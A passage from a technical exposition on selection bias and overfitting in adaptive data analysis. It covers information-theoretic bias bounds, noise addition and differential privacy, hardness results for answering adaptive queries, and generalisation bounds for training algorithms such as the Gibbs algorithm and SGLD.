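Using the indicators instead of the p-values gives a much lower bound. In the example with five tests, the choice of test carries log 5 = 1.61 nats of information about the p-values, which would give a bound of 89%. It carries only 0.35 nats about which p-values are below 0.05, because in most datasets none are, and the indicators then give no information about which test she will report. This lowers the bound to 44%, still about twice the true 23%. If the tests are correlated, the information can be lower than for the same number of independent tests.

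The smallest of m independent p-values is typically around 1/m. Since choosing the smallest uses log m nats of information, Russo and Zou suggest that an analyst who uses I nats is very unlikely to see a p-value much smaller than e^(−I). This rule of thumb is good for someone who searches equally hard every time, but it can fail for someone who searches only occasionally. Suppose a researcher usually reports one test chosen in advance, but in 7% of studies, picked at random, she runs a million tests and reports the smallest p-value. She uses about 1 nat, so by the rule of thumb she is very unlikely to see a p-value much smaller than 0.37. Yet in nearly 5% of her studies, she reports a p-value below one in a million.

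The theorem allows for this, since it bounds the probability at 28% when ε is one in a million and the information usage is 1 nat. The older inequality from Smith's survey, which bounds the probability by (I + log 2)/log(1/ε), gives 12%. Russo and Zou's bound is tighter when the information usage is very small. With 0.01 nats and an ε of 0.001, it gives 4%, compared with 10% from the older inequality.

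### Splitting a time series

Splitting a dataset removes selection bias only if the parts are independent. In a time series, noise in the first part can carry over into the second. Russo and Zou analyse a common remedy of dividing the series into three consecutive parts, selecting with the first, estimating with the third and discarding the middle.

They assume that the series is a Markov chain, which means that each value depends on the past only through the value immediately before it. They also assume that the chain forgets its starting point at an exponential rate: τ steps after any start, the KL divergence from its long-run distribution is at most c₀e^(−c₁τ) for some constants c₀ and c₁. Everything that connects the first part with the third has to pass through the last observation before the gap and the first one after it. By the data-processing inequality, the choice can carry no more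 information about the estimates than those two observations carry about each other. If she discards g observations,

I(T;φ) ≤ c₀e^(−c₁g).

Suppose the series is normal and successive values have a correlation of 0.9. A normal variable can start arbitrarily far from its mean, so no single constant c₀ works for every starting value. We can still calculate the information between the two observations directly. If they are τ steps apart, it is −½ log(1 − 0.9^(2τ)). With no gap, the bias is at most 1.3 standard errors of the final estimate. Discarding 10 observations lowers this limit to 0.32, discarding 20 to 0.11, and discarding 50 to 0.005. The actual bias may be much lower, since an average over a long third part depends very little on its first observation.

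The data in the gap go unused, and the analyst has to know roughly how fast the dependence fades. A series whose dependence fades slowly needs a longer gap, and one that is not a Markov chain needs a different argument.

### The value of perfect information

The same theorem limits how much a decision-maker could gain by learning the truth before acting. Suppose she has to choose one of several actions, and the payoff f_θ(x) of action x depends on an unknown quantity θ. She has a probability distribution for θ, and μ(x) is the average payoff of action x under it. Without further information, she does best by taking the action with the highest μ(x). If she could learn θ first, she would take X*, the best action for that θ. The value of perfect information is the difference between the average payoffs in these two cases.

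Here the payoffs play the part of the candidate estimates, and X* plays the part of the selection. Picking X* at random, without looking at θ, can't beat the action with the highest average, so max μ(x) is at least E[μ(X*)]. The value of perfect information is therefore at most E[f_θ(X*) − μ(X*)], which has the same form as selection bias. If each payoff minus its average is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then

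E[max f_θ(x)] − max μ(x) ≤ σ √(2H(X*)).

Suppose a firm has to choose one of ten designs, and it believes the designs' profits are independent and normal with the same mean and a standard deviation of $100,000. Each design is equally likely to be the best, so the entropy is log 10, and research that revealed all ten profits would be worth at most about $215,000 (the exact value is $154,000). If the firm instead expects different profits from the designs, so that one has a 95% chance of being the best and the others share the remaining 5% equally, the limit falls to about $79,000. A firm can use this limit to rule out research that costs more than it could be worth, and it only needs to know how uncertain it is about which design is best.

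### Correcting the estimate instead of bounding the bias

An analyst who can write down her selection rule can correct an estimate for selection bias instead of only bounding the bias. Selective inference, the approach of Fithian and colleagues, does this using the distribution of an estimate given that the rule selected it. Suppose she reports an average only if it exceeds 0.30, and its standard error is 0.1. If she observes 0.32, she can correct it to the true value at which a reported average would be equally likely to fall above or below 0.32, which is about −0.01. If she observes 0.50, the same calculation gives 0.497. The correction is much smaller because an average of 0.50 would almost certainly have passed the cutoff anyway, while 0.32 may have passed only by chance.

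An information bound is the same for both reports because it limits the average bias over all the datasets the analyst might have received. It also doesn't provide a confidence interval for the effect she selected, as selective inference can. But Russo and Zou note that selective inference requires the analyst to specify the candidate models and the selection rule before she sees the data, and that both have to be simple enough to analyse mathematically.

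Bob can't meet those conditions, but he can still use the bound. If his data are roughly normal and his early steps used only averages, he can subtract 0.118 from his top correlation, and the result will not overstate the truth on average. This would reduce a correlation of 0.30 to 0.18 and leave nothing of a correlation of 0.11. The correction is probably much too large for the 0.30 correlation, because a correlation nine standard errors from zero would be the largest in almost any dataset and have little bias. To justify a smaller correction, he would need to show that his choice was predictable.

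## Repeated queries and the use of added noise

Bob made only a few choices before he reported a correlation. An analyst who keeps querying the same data can end up with a far larger bias, even if each query is harmless by itself. Russo and Zou take an example from Dwork and colleagues. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, and each record has 2,500 coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst asks for the average of every coordinate. Each answer has a standard error of 0.01, so nearly all are within 0.03 of the true value, 0.

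She then looks for a weighted combination of the coordinates with a high average. She keeps the sum of the squared weights at 1, so any combination chosen in advance would also have a standard error of 0.01. The best weights are proportional to the averages she has just seen, and they give a sample average of √(2,500 × 0.01²) = 0.5. The true average is zero, so the error is 50 standard errors. With k coordinates, n records and a standard deviation of σ, the error is about σ√(k/n).

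If she had reported the largest single average, the bias would have been only about 0.035. The combination has a much larger bias because it gives each coordinate the same sign as its chance error, so 2,500 small errors add up instead of cancelling. Even if she learned only the sign of each average, she could still reach a bias of 0.40.

She would also expect an error of 0.5 if she split the data into 2,500 parts of four records each and used a new part for each query, since four records give a standard error of 0.5. In the worst case, then, exact answers from the whole dataset are no more accurate than answers from separate samples of four records.

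### Adding up the information in each answer

To limit this kind of error for any strategy, Russo and Zou track what the analyst learns at each step. At step j she chooses a candidate T_j and receives an answer Y_j, which may be the estimate itself or the estimate plus noise. Let H_k be the history of her first k choices and answers. Her next choice, T_{k+1}, depends on the data only through this history, so by the data-processing inequality

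I(T_{k+1};φ) ≤ I(H_k;φ).

The chain rule for mutual information splits the right-hand side into steps. For any variables A, B and X,

I((A,B);X) = I(A;X) + I(B;X|A),

where the last term is the average information that B provides about X when A is already known. For example, learning whether a die roll is even provides 0.69 nats. Learning whether it is above 3 would also provide 0.69 nats by itself, but it adds only 0.64 once we know the parity, because even rolls are more often high.

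Applying the rule to one step at a time gives

I(H_k;φ) = Σ [ I(T_j;φ | H_{j−1}) + I(Y_j;φ | H_{j−1}, T_j) ],

where j runs from 1 to k. The first term in each step is zero, because the analyst chooses T_j using only the history and perhaps a coin toss of her own. In the second term, Y_j is the estimate she asked about plus fresh noise, so it carries no information about the other estimates beyond what that estimate carries. Therefore

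I(T_{k+1};φ) ≤ Σ I(Y_j;φ_{T_j} | H_{j−1}, T_j).

The information behind her final choice is at most the sum of the information in the answers, however she used them.

This lets the data holder set a limit on the total information that the answers reveal. If every estimate has a standard error of s, then by the main theorem the bias stays below b as long as the total information is at most b²/(2s²). With s = 0.01 and b = 0.05, the limit is 12.5 nats. If each answer has normal noise with standard deviation 0.01, it reveals at most 0.35 nats, so the limit allows 36 answers. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, each answer reveals at most about 0.005 nats, and the limit allows 2,512. An exact answer reveals an infinite amount of information, because a normally distributed average has unlimited digits.

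Asking the same question twice reveals less information than asking two unrelated questions. With noise of 0.01, the second answer reveals 0.20 nats instead of 0.35, because the first has already removed half the variance. When the estimates are jointly normal, earlier answers can only reduce the information that later ones reveal. With other distributions, an earlier answer can show that some estimate is more uncertain than it seemed, and the answer to a question about that estimate may then reveal more than it would have at the start.

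### How much noise to add

Suppose we know that the analyst will ask k questions, and we add normal noise with standard deviation ω to every answer. Each answer costs at most s²/(2ω²) nats, so the total is at most ks²/(2ω²), and the main theorem limits the bias to

s √(2 × ks²/(2ω²)) = s²√k/ω.

Increasing the noise ω lowers this limit, s²√k/ω, but adds more error to each answer. The limit and the added error are equal when ω = s·k^(1/4). With s = σ/√n, each is then σk^(1/4)/√n. For n = 10,000 records, k = 2,500 questions and σ = 1, this is about 0.07, compared with 0.5 for exact answers.

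If we don't know k in advance, we can let the noise grow. Russo and Zou give the noise at question j a standard deviation of s·j^(1/4). In the example it is 0.01 for the first answer, 0.03 for the hundredth and 0.07 for the last. Answer j now costs at most 1/(2√j) nats, and these costs add up to at most √k. The bias is therefore at most

s √(2√k) = √2 · σk^(1/4)/√n,

which is 0.10 in the example. The next answer also contains noise of about s·k^(1/4), so its average error is again of order σk^(1/4)/√n.

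The constants that this leaves out are modest if we use Xu and Raginsky's bound on the absolute error, which limits the average error of the next answer to 0.16. Russo and Zou's own constant would make the guarantee useless here. The analyst from the opening example can nearly reach the limit of 0.10 despite this noise. If she gives more weight to the earlier, more reliable answers, her combination has a bias of 0.096.

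The error can be as large as σ after about n questions if the answers are exact, but only after about n² questions if noise is added, which is 100 million for 10,000 records. However, the noise makes answers several times less accurate for someone who fixed all her questions in advance and would otherwise have had errors of about 0.01.

### Matching the noise to the question

Many questions have much less sampling error than others. If 1% of people have a property, a record's value for it (1 or 0) has a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.50 if half of them have it. Noise designed for differential privacy depends on the range of possible values, which is the same for both properties. The difference between two predictors that nearly always agree also varies much less than its range allows.

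Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, scale the noise to the variance of each question instead. Their algorithm computes the average and the variance σ_j² of question j over the sample, then adds normal noise with variance

max(σ_j²/t, 1/T), where t = n√(2 log(2k)/k) and T = n²/k.

With 10,000 records and 100 questions, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0088 for the common property and 0.0017 for the one that 1% of people have. The formula's second term sets a minimum of 0.001, which applies to properties that fewer than about one in 300 people have.

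The proof also uses mutual information. Feldman and Steinke remove each record in turn, measure the KL divergence between the algorithm's output with and without it, and average over the records. The average can be low even if the output completely reveals one person's record, so it would be a poor definition of privacy, but revealing one record in 10,000 does little to help an analyst overfit. These averages add up over successive questions, and n times their sum is an upper bound on the mutual information between the dataset and all the answers, which is 33 nats in the example.

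Apart from a logarithmic factor and a constant, the resulting errors are what one would get by using n/√k fresh records for each question. The constant matters in the example, where the theorem limits the expected error to 0.11 for the common property and 0.023 for the rare one, even if each is the worst-answered question. Because the theorem limits only the average error, a limit that holds with 90% probability is ten times larger, which is useless for the common property. An earlier algorithm by the same authors gives stronger guarantees against rare failures but is more complicated.

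### Choosing at random among high estimates

An analyst can also add noise to the final choice instead of the answers. Russo and Zou look for the most random selection rule, as measured by entropy, whose selected estimate still reaches a given average value. That rule picks candidate i, with estimate φ_i, with probability proportional to exp(βφ_i). When β = 0, every candidate is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches picking the largest estimate. In differential privacy, this rule is called the exponential mechanism.

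Suppose β = 10 for the thousand null averages. An average that is 0.1 higher is e times as likely to be selected. The bias falls from 0.324 to 0.100, and the information usage from 6.9 nats to 0.5. Every measurement still has the same overall chance of selection, but knowing all the averages no longer determines which one is selected. The bound on the bias is also 0.100, because this rule tilts the noise in the way that makes the Donsker–Varadhan inequality an equality.

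For independent normal estimates with standard error s, integration by parts gives the bias of this rule as

βs² (1 − E[Σ π_i²]),

where π_i is the probability of picking candidate i given the estimates. The bias is therefore never more than βs², whatever the true values are. But it can be higher than the bias from simply picking the largest. Information usage is H(T) − H(T|φ), and random selection can raise both terms. Suppose one of the thousand measurements has a true effect of 0.7. Picking the largest average finds it 99.97% of the time, with a bias of 0.0002. The random rule with β = 10 finds it only 42% of the time and has a bias of 0.078.

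Russo and Zou simulated the cost in accuracy with 1,000 real effects of equal size among 100,000 null ones. The analyst selected 100 estimates, either the largest or a random set with β = 2, and they counted the share that were real. Calculating the expected results for the same set-up, with effects and bias in standard errors, gives:

| Size of real effects | Share real, largest 100 | Share real, random rule | Bias, largest 100 | Bias, random rule |
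|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 73% | 29% | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 99% | 70% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 100% | 94% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Random selection is a poor tradeoff at an effect size of 3, where it reduces accuracy by 29 percentage points and lowers the bias by about a tenth. It looks better at an effect size of 4, where it lowers the bias by a fifth and still selects mostly real effects.

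### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists used blind analysis long before this theory. A computer alters the data, and the researchers see the real result only after they have written their programs and decided how to process the data. Stanford News (2015) reported a proposal by the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter to use the method more widely to reduce bias in research. Christensen, a scientist at the research-transparency group BITSS, noted that the method was already familiar in particle physics and that the social sciences could adopt it.

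Russo and Zou list adding noise, removing data points and switching labels as ways to hide the data, and they treat adding noise as a case of their noisy answers. Each method's protection depends on what it leaves visible. If a computer shuffles people's weight changes before Bob sees them, he can test his code and choose a rule for outliers while learning almost nothing about the true correlations, but he can't search for promising genes. If it adds the same secret number to every estimate, he can't steer a result towards the value he expects, but he can still see which estimate is largest. Hiding the data stops working once he sees the real result, so any change he makes afterwards counts as selection again.

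### Why efficient methods stop near n² questions

Hardt and Ullman showed in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that no efficient algorithm can reliably answer more than about n³ questions when an analyst chooses them adaptively. An algorithm is efficient here if its computing time grows no faster than a power of n and the number of attributes per record. Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered the limit to order n² in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, which matches what added noise achieves. Both proofs assume that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography relies on them.

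The proofs construct an analyst who knows the population but not the sample, and works out from the answers which records are in the sample. They use a method for catching film pirates, in which a studio hides a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy. If several customers merge their copies into a pirated one, any mark that all their copies share will survive, and if the patterns are well designed, the studio can trace at least one of those customers.

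In the statistical version, each question assigns a random 0 or 1 to every possible record. The algorithm doesn't know the true average, so it has to base an accurate answer on the records it holds. Over many questions, the values of those records therefore agree with the answers more often than the values of other records do, so the analyst can identify the records in the sample. An algorithm could avoid this by reading the question's values for records outside its sample, so the analyst encrypts each value with a key stored in the corresponding record. The algorithm can then read only the values for records it holds.

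Once the analyst has identified a record, she leaves it out of later questions. Hardt and Ullman needed about n² questions for each of the n records. Steinke and Ullman designed patterns that reveal almost all the records with on the order of n² questions in total. The analyst can then ask a question whose answer on the sample differs from its answer on the population.

The attack requires records with many attributes. If each record has d yes-or-no attributes and n is much larger than 2^d, the sample closely matches the whole population and gives an accurate answer to every question. If d is of order n², the limit holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing power, and the proof does not use cryptography. Between these extremes, slow algorithms can answer exponentially many questions. Hardt and Ullman point out that genetic studies may have hundreds of patients and millions of positions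 in the genome.

Most researchers are nothing like the analyst in these proofs, an adversary who knows the secret keys in the population. According to a survey of later work by Cohen and colleagues, the limit of about n² remains even if someone else chooses the population and the analyst has no such secrets, though it is still a worst-case limit. Answering k adaptive questions requires a sample of order √k, while k questions fixed in advance need one of order log k. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) describes this gap as exponential and asks when checking the results of an adaptive analysis could take less data than producing them.

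### Whether the noise has to be random

Every general method that can answer n² questions adds random noise. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) that a method without randomness fails after order n log n questions if the analyst has unlimited computing power.

Their analyst can simulate a deterministic algorithm on every dataset it might hold. In the simplest version, the population consists of N equally likely points, and the algorithm sees a question's values only for the points in its sample. The analyst considers a series of questions, where question j assigns 1 to the first j points and 0 to the rest. An accurate algorithm answers close to 0 at the start of the series and close to 1 at the end, whatever its dataset. Each question differs from the one before it at only one point, so the algorithm's answer can change only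 if its dataset contains that point. For some question in the series, the algorithm must therefore answer above 0.5 on a large share of the possible datasets and below 0.5 on another large share. The analyst asks that question, and any answer rules out at least a tenth of the remaining datasets. She then builds a new series for those that are left.

With 10,000 records, this takes at most about 1.2 million questions, while n² is 100 million. Cohen and colleagues extended the attack to algorithms that can read the whole question. They hid each point at a random place in a vastly larger set and filled the other places with random values. Their first version, in July 2026, needed special assumptions for this step, and they obtained the general proof with ChatGPT (Astra 6). If the algorithm has b random bits, the attack still works after order n log n + b questions, so an algorithm that answers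 order n² questions needs nearly that many random bits.

This result holds only if the analyst has unlimited computing power. Against an analyst with limited computing power, a deterministic algorithm can extract a few random bits from the sample and stretch them with a pseudorandom generator. If secure generators exist, this method can answer about n² questions, as many as with true randomness. Noise from standard software is therefore good enough in practice, provided the generator is cryptographically secure and its seed stays secret.

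### Correlated records and known populations

The limit of n² assumes independent records. When records are correlated, some questions have no reliable answer even if the analyst fixes them in advance. Researchers therefore often allow only concentrated questions, for which the average in a fresh sample is very likely to be close to the true average. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) proves that adding noise then supports only about n questions, and gives a simple algorithm that nearly reaches this number.

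Their attack uses samples made of a few distinct elements, each repeated many times and each from a different part of the population. The sample average for a question about one part can vary only slightly, so it is concentrated, but the answers still help the analyst identify that part's repeated element. Once she knows the elements, she can ask a question whose sample average is far from the population average.

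This doesn't contradict Russo and Zou's result, which also allows correlated records but assumes that the estimates are jointly normal, so very large errors are extremely rare. Concentration limits how often a sample average is off by more than some small amount, but not the size of those errors. Suppose the data are equally likely to be any of 10,000 samples with no records in common, and question i is what fraction of the records belong to sample i. The true average for every question is 0.0001. Each question's sample average is far from the true average in only one of the 10,000 samples, but an analyst who asks all the questions is certain to find the one whose sample average is 1.

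A known population can instead make the problem easier. Huh (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, assumes that the algorithm can draw records from a known reference distribution, and that no record is more than 1/λ times as likely in the real population as in the reference. Suppose we know how people's features are distributed but not how the features determine a yes-or-no label. If the reference uses the known feature distribution and assigns labels by coin toss, any record is at most twice as likely in the real population, so λ = ½. In the hardness proofs, by contrast, secret keys make the real records a tiny fraction of those that a known reference would produce.

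Huh's algorithm keeps an approximate summary of the data and answers from it whenever the summary is close to the sample average. Otherwise it returns a rounded sample average and corrects the summary. It makes at most on the order of 1/(λε²) corrections, where ε is the permitted error, no matter how many questions the analyst asks. A short list of the corrections is therefore enough to reconstruct the whole exchange, so the description-length argument of Dwork and colleagues applies without adding noise for privacy. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions.

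The constants are again large. With λ = ½ and a permitted error of ε = 0.1, the proof allows about 25,600 corrections, and the required sample size grows like 1/ε⁴. Adding noise therefore requires less data unless the number of questions is enormous.

### Counting rounds instead of questions

The analyst who combined 2,500 coordinates could have sent her first 2,500 questions as a single batch, because she asked them all before using any of the answers. Her analysis therefore had only two rounds. If we had known this, we could have answered the first round from half the data and the last question from the other half. Her final answer would then have had no selection bias and a standard error of 0.014, much better than the 0.07 we get by adding noise.

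*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2024; posted online by its authors in August 2026) presents AdaptFun, a tool that uses an analysis's code to find an upper limit on the number of rounds. It traces which questions depend on earlier answers and how often each loop can run, then looks for the longest chain of dependent questions. For r rounds and k questions, the authors recommend splitting the data if √k is much larger than r√(log k), adding normal noise if it is much smaller, and using Thresholdout if the two are close. In the example above, √k is 50 and r√(log k) is 5.6, so the rule correctly recommends splitting.

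They call the rule rough because it ignores the constants in the theorems. It also uses √k, although the error with Gaussian noise grows only as k^(1/4), so it may recommend splitting when noise would work better. In their tests, the recommended method was usually the best. For a two-round analysis, splitting reduced the error from 0.050 to 0.028. For one with many rounds, noise reduced the error from 0.211 to 0.059, while with splitting it was 0.220. The tool can overestimate the number of rounds when a program has several branches, and its most precise version took too long on three of the 25 test programs, which had deeply nested loops. It also needs the whole analysis written as a program, so it can't be used for an exploration like Bob's.

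## Prediction: training error as a selected estimate

A predictor's error on its own training data is also an estimate selected using the data that produced it. Each predictor that training could return is a candidate. Its error on the training data is the estimate φ_i, its average error on new data is the true value μ_i, and training is the selection rule T. Training favours predictors with low training error, so the selected estimate tends to be too low. The generalisation gap, E[μ_T − φ_T], is the selection bias with its sign reversed, and the main theorem bounds it because the theorem bounds the bias in both directions.

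If we score a classifier by the share of cases it gets wrong, each case contributes 0 or 1, which is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2. The average over n cases has parameter 1/(2√n), and the theorem becomes

generalisation gap ≤ √( I(T;φ) / (2n) ).

Suppose a firm tests 1,024 useless classifiers on 10,000 cases and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Each classifier is wrong half the time on new data, and their mistakes are independent. The chosen classifier's error on the 10,000 cases is about 48.4% on average, which is 1.6 percentage points below its error on new data. Russo and Zou's bound on this gap is 1.9 points.

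### Classifiers and VC dimension

Most training methods choose from infinitely many predictors, because a weight can take any value. Russo and Zou handle this case by holding the inputs x of the n training examples fixed and treating only the labels Y as random. Two classifiers that give the same answers on all n inputs then have the same training error, so they count as one candidate. There are at most 2^n different sets of answers, however many classifiers there are. If f̂(x) is the set of answers that the trained classifier gives, the result is

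generalisation gap ≤ √( I(f̂(x);Y) / (2n) ).

The published proof misprints the sub-Gaussian parameter, but the correct value, 1/(2√n), gives this result.

Many families of classifiers can produce far fewer than 2^n sets of answers. The standard measure of a family's flexibility is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Classifiers that answer "yes" whenever a single measurement exceeds some cutoff have VC dimension 1, because they can give one input either label but can't answer "yes" for a smaller value and "no" for a larger one. Linear classifiers that answer according to the sign of a weighted sum of d features have VC dimension d.

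A result called Sauer's lemma states that a family of dimension d can give at most (en/d)^d different sets of answers on n inputs, if n is at least d. The information is at most the logarithm of this number:

I(f̂(x);Y) ≤ d log(en/d).

With 10,000 examples and a dimension of 10, the limit is 79 nats, and the gap is at most about 6.3 percentage points. The true gap can be much smaller. If the labels are coin tosses and the ten features are independent and normal, fitting the weights by least squares gives a gap of about 1.2 percentage points. Choosing the weights with the fewest training errors would give a larger gap, because it fits the noise in the labels more closely.

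VC dimension depends only on the family of classifiers, while information usage also depends on the data and the training method. If a classifier can memorise every training label and the labels are coin tosses, its information usage is n log 2 nats, and the bound on the gap is 59 points whatever the sample size. The true gap is 50 points, because the classifier makes no training errors and is wrong half the time on fresh labels. If each input instead has a usual label, and 5% of labels differ from it at random, the VC dimension is unchanged but there is less noise to memorise. The bound falls to 32 points and the true gap to 9.5.

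If the labels contain no noise, the information usage and the gap are both zero. However, this gap compares the training labels with fresh labels for the same inputs, so a classifier that memorised its training set could have no gap and still be useless on new inputs.

### From training errors to the whole training set

Xu and Raginsky let the inputs vary as well. They write S for the training set of n independent examples and W for the predictor that the algorithm returns, and they bound the gap using the input-output mutual information I(S;W). Their lemma compares two dependent variables with independent copies of them. Here the variables are S and W. As before, we subtract the true value, so the function is the predictor's average loss on S minus its average loss on new data. In the independent version, the algorithm trains on one dataset and we score the predictor on another, so the average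 difference is zero. If the loss of every fixed predictor on a random example is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then

|generalisation gap| ≤ √( 2σ² I(S;W) / n ).

Russo and Zou's bound follows from the same lemma if we replace S with the list of every predictor's training error. I(S;W) is never smaller than the quantity in their bound, and it can be larger. Suppose software chooses one of 1,000 classifiers and stores a 64-bit checksum of the training file with it. The checksum has no effect on the classifier's answers, but it could add 44 nats to I(S;W), which would raise the bound based on I(S;W) from 1.9 points to 5.1.

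Calculating Russo and Zou's quantity, however, requires the joint distribution of the training errors of every possible predictor. We can often bound I(S;W) from a description of the algorithm, for example by counting its possible outputs or adding up the information each step reveals. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026), which studies training on altered copies of the data, points out that I(S;W) also depends on the loss function, although the loss does not appear in its definition. The loss influences which predictor the algorithm returns.

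For a finite list of k predictors, I(S;W) is at most log k. Any predictor stored on a computer belongs to a finite list, but the list can be very long. Ten weights of 32 bits each allow 2^320 predictors, so with 10,000 examples the bound on the gap is 10.5 percentage points. A network with a million 16-bit weights would need about 550 million examples to bring the bound down to 10 points.

Coarser rounding gives lower limits. Xu and Raginsky consider d weights whose squares add up to at most B², and round them to a grid with at most (2B√(dn))^d points. With ten weights, B = 1 and 10,000 examples, the limit is 5.7 percentage points. This limit applies only to the rounded predictor, which may give different answers from the original in close cases.

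They also show how to use VC dimension when the inputs vary. The algorithm lists one classifier for each set of answers the family can give on the inputs in the first half of the data, then picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the second half. For a family of dimension 10 and 5,000 examples in each half, the list has at most 5,001^10 entries. The choice therefore carries at most 85 nats of information, so the error on the second half understates the error on new data by at most 9.2 points on average. This bound is weaker than the 6.3 points for fixed inputs, but it covers inputs the algorithm has never seen.

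### Choosing features and fitting on the same data

Analysts often choose which features to use and then fit a model to the same data. Let W₁ be the choice of features and W₂ the fitted parameters. The chain rule, used earlier for repeated queries, splits the information between the two stages. To derive it, we write the information as a reduction in entropy:

I(S;W₁,W₂) = H(W₁,W₂) − H(W₁,W₂|S).

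The entropy of a pair is the entropy of its first member plus the entropy that remains in the second once we know the first. Applying this to both terms gives

I(S;W₁,W₂) = [H(W₁) + H(W₂|W₁)] − [H(W₁|S) + H(W₂|W₁,S)]
= I(S;W₁) + I(S;W₂|W₁).

The total information used by the analysis is therefore the information used to choose the features plus the information used in fitting once the features are known. Xu and Raginsky point out that the same rule applies to boosting, which trains a series of simple predictors, using the results of earlier ones to guide later ones.

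Suppose there are 2^10 possible feature sets, 2^20 possible parameter settings for each, and 10,000 cases. The first stage uses at most 10 log 2 = 6.9 nats and the second at most 20 log 2 = 13.9 nats. If both stages use all the data, the gap is at most √(20.8/20,000), or 3.2 percentage points.

The analyst could instead choose the features with one half of the data and fit the parameters with the other. The choice of features is then independent of the second half, so only the 13.9 nats from fitting count. But the second half has only 5,000 cases, so the limit is √(13.9/10,000), or 3.7 points. Reusing all the data gives the better guarantee here, although it uses more information. With equal halves, splitting gives a lower limit only if the first stage uses more information than the second. With 2^40 feature sets, for example, the limit would be 4.6 points with full reuse and still 3.7 with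 splitting.

Full reuse looks even better if the choice of features is predictable. If one feature set is chosen in 99% of datasets and the others share the remaining 1% equally, the first stage uses at most 0.13 nats instead of 6.9. The limit is then 2.6 points, the same to one decimal place as if the analyst had fixed the features in advance. Russo and Zou's analysis holds the inputs fixed, so an analyst who chooses features without looking at the labels, for instance by dropping those that hardly vary, uses no information in the first stage.

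These figures are upper limits on how far the training error understates the error on new data. An analyst who only needs to estimate the final model's error can set aside 2,000 cases, use the other 8,000 for both stages, and test the finished model once on the 2,000. Because the test data are fresh, this estimate has no selection bias, and its standard error is at most 1.1 points. But the model learns from 8,000 cases instead of 10,000, so it will probably be a little worse.

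### Penalising information

An algorithm can also limit information directly, by minimising the training loss plus a penalty on I(S;W). Let L_S(w) be the average loss of predictor w on the training set. Xu and Raginsky look for the random training rule that minimises

E[L_S(W)] + I(S;W)/β,

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The difficulty is that I(S;W) depends on the unknown distribution of the data. They therefore choose a fixed distribution Q over predictors before seeing the data, and replace I(S;W) with the average KL divergence from Q of the distribution that the algorithm uses to pick W. This average equals I(S;W) plus the divergence of W's overall distribution from Q, so it is never smaller than I(S;W).

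We can now solve the problem separately for each training set. Define

G(w) = Q(w) exp(−β L_S(w)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any distribution P that the algorithm might use, substituting this definition gives

E_P[L_S(W)] + D(P‖Q)/β = ( D(P‖G) − log Z ) / β.

Only D(P‖G) depends on P, and it reaches its minimum of zero when P = G, so the best rule is to draw a predictor from G. This is the Gibbs algorithm, which has the same exponential form as Russo and Zou's rule for choosing at random among high estimates.

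The algorithm's generalisation gap has an exact formula. The logarithm of G(w) is −βL_S(w) plus one term that depends only on w and another that depends only on S. If we replace S and W with independent copies, the averages of those two terms stay the same, so the average of log G(W) changes only through the loss, and it falls by β times the gap. This fall also equals I(S;W) plus the same divergence with its two distributions swapped, called the lautum information (from "mutual" spelled backwards). Therefore

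gap = ( I(S;W) + lautum information ) / β.

For losses between 0 and 1, a simple bound follows. Lautum information can't be negative, so I(S;W) is at most β times the gap. Putting this into the bound gap ≤ √(I(S;W)/(2n)) and solving for the gap gives

gap ≤ β/(2n).

Zhu and Bu (2024) show in *Information-theoretic Analysis of the Gibbs Algorithm* that the two kinds of information become equal as n grows with β fixed. The limit then approaches β/(4n), which a fair-coin example attains.

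A small gap is useful only if the predictor is also good. With β = 0, for example, the algorithm has no gap because it ignores the data. Suppose there are 2^30 predictors and 10,000 examples, and Q treats all the predictors equally. The guarantee on the final predictor's error is best when β is about 645. The gap is then at most 3.2 percentage points, but the penalty can raise the training error by another 3.2, so the final predictor's error may be up to 6.4 points above that of the best one. Picking the predictor with the lowest training error has a stronger guarantee, since its error is on average at most 3.2 points above that of the best one.

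The penalty improves the guarantee only if the analyst knows something about which predictors are likely to be good. If Q gives the best predictor a probability of 1%, the guarantee improves to 3.0 points with a suitable β, and it stays the same however many other predictors there are.

Common training techniques can have a similar effect without an explicit penalty. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes noise in training steps, data augmentation (training on altered copies of examples) and dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training) as ways to reduce the information the model contains about the data. This could explain why they may reduce overfitting, but we still have to calculate how much information each removes.

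### Noise in iterative training

We can do the calculation for noise in training steps. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm takes one example or a small batch, finds the direction in which changing the weights would reduce the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short distance that way. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to every step.

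Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, add up the information that enters at each step. Suppose step t multiplies a direction of length at most L by a step size η_t, then adds normal noise with standard deviation σ_t to each weight. Someone who knew the weights before and after the step would see a move of length at most η_t L, hidden by the noise. The move reveals at most η_t²L²/(2σ_t²) nats about the example behind it. By the chain rule,

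I(S;W) ≤ Σ η_t² L² / (2σ_t²),

where the sum runs over all the steps. The number of weights does not appear in this formula. The result also holds if the final predictor is an average of the weights from several steps, or any other function of the path. It does require that the choice of the next example not depend on the current weights, so it excludes methods that look for examples the model still gets wrong.

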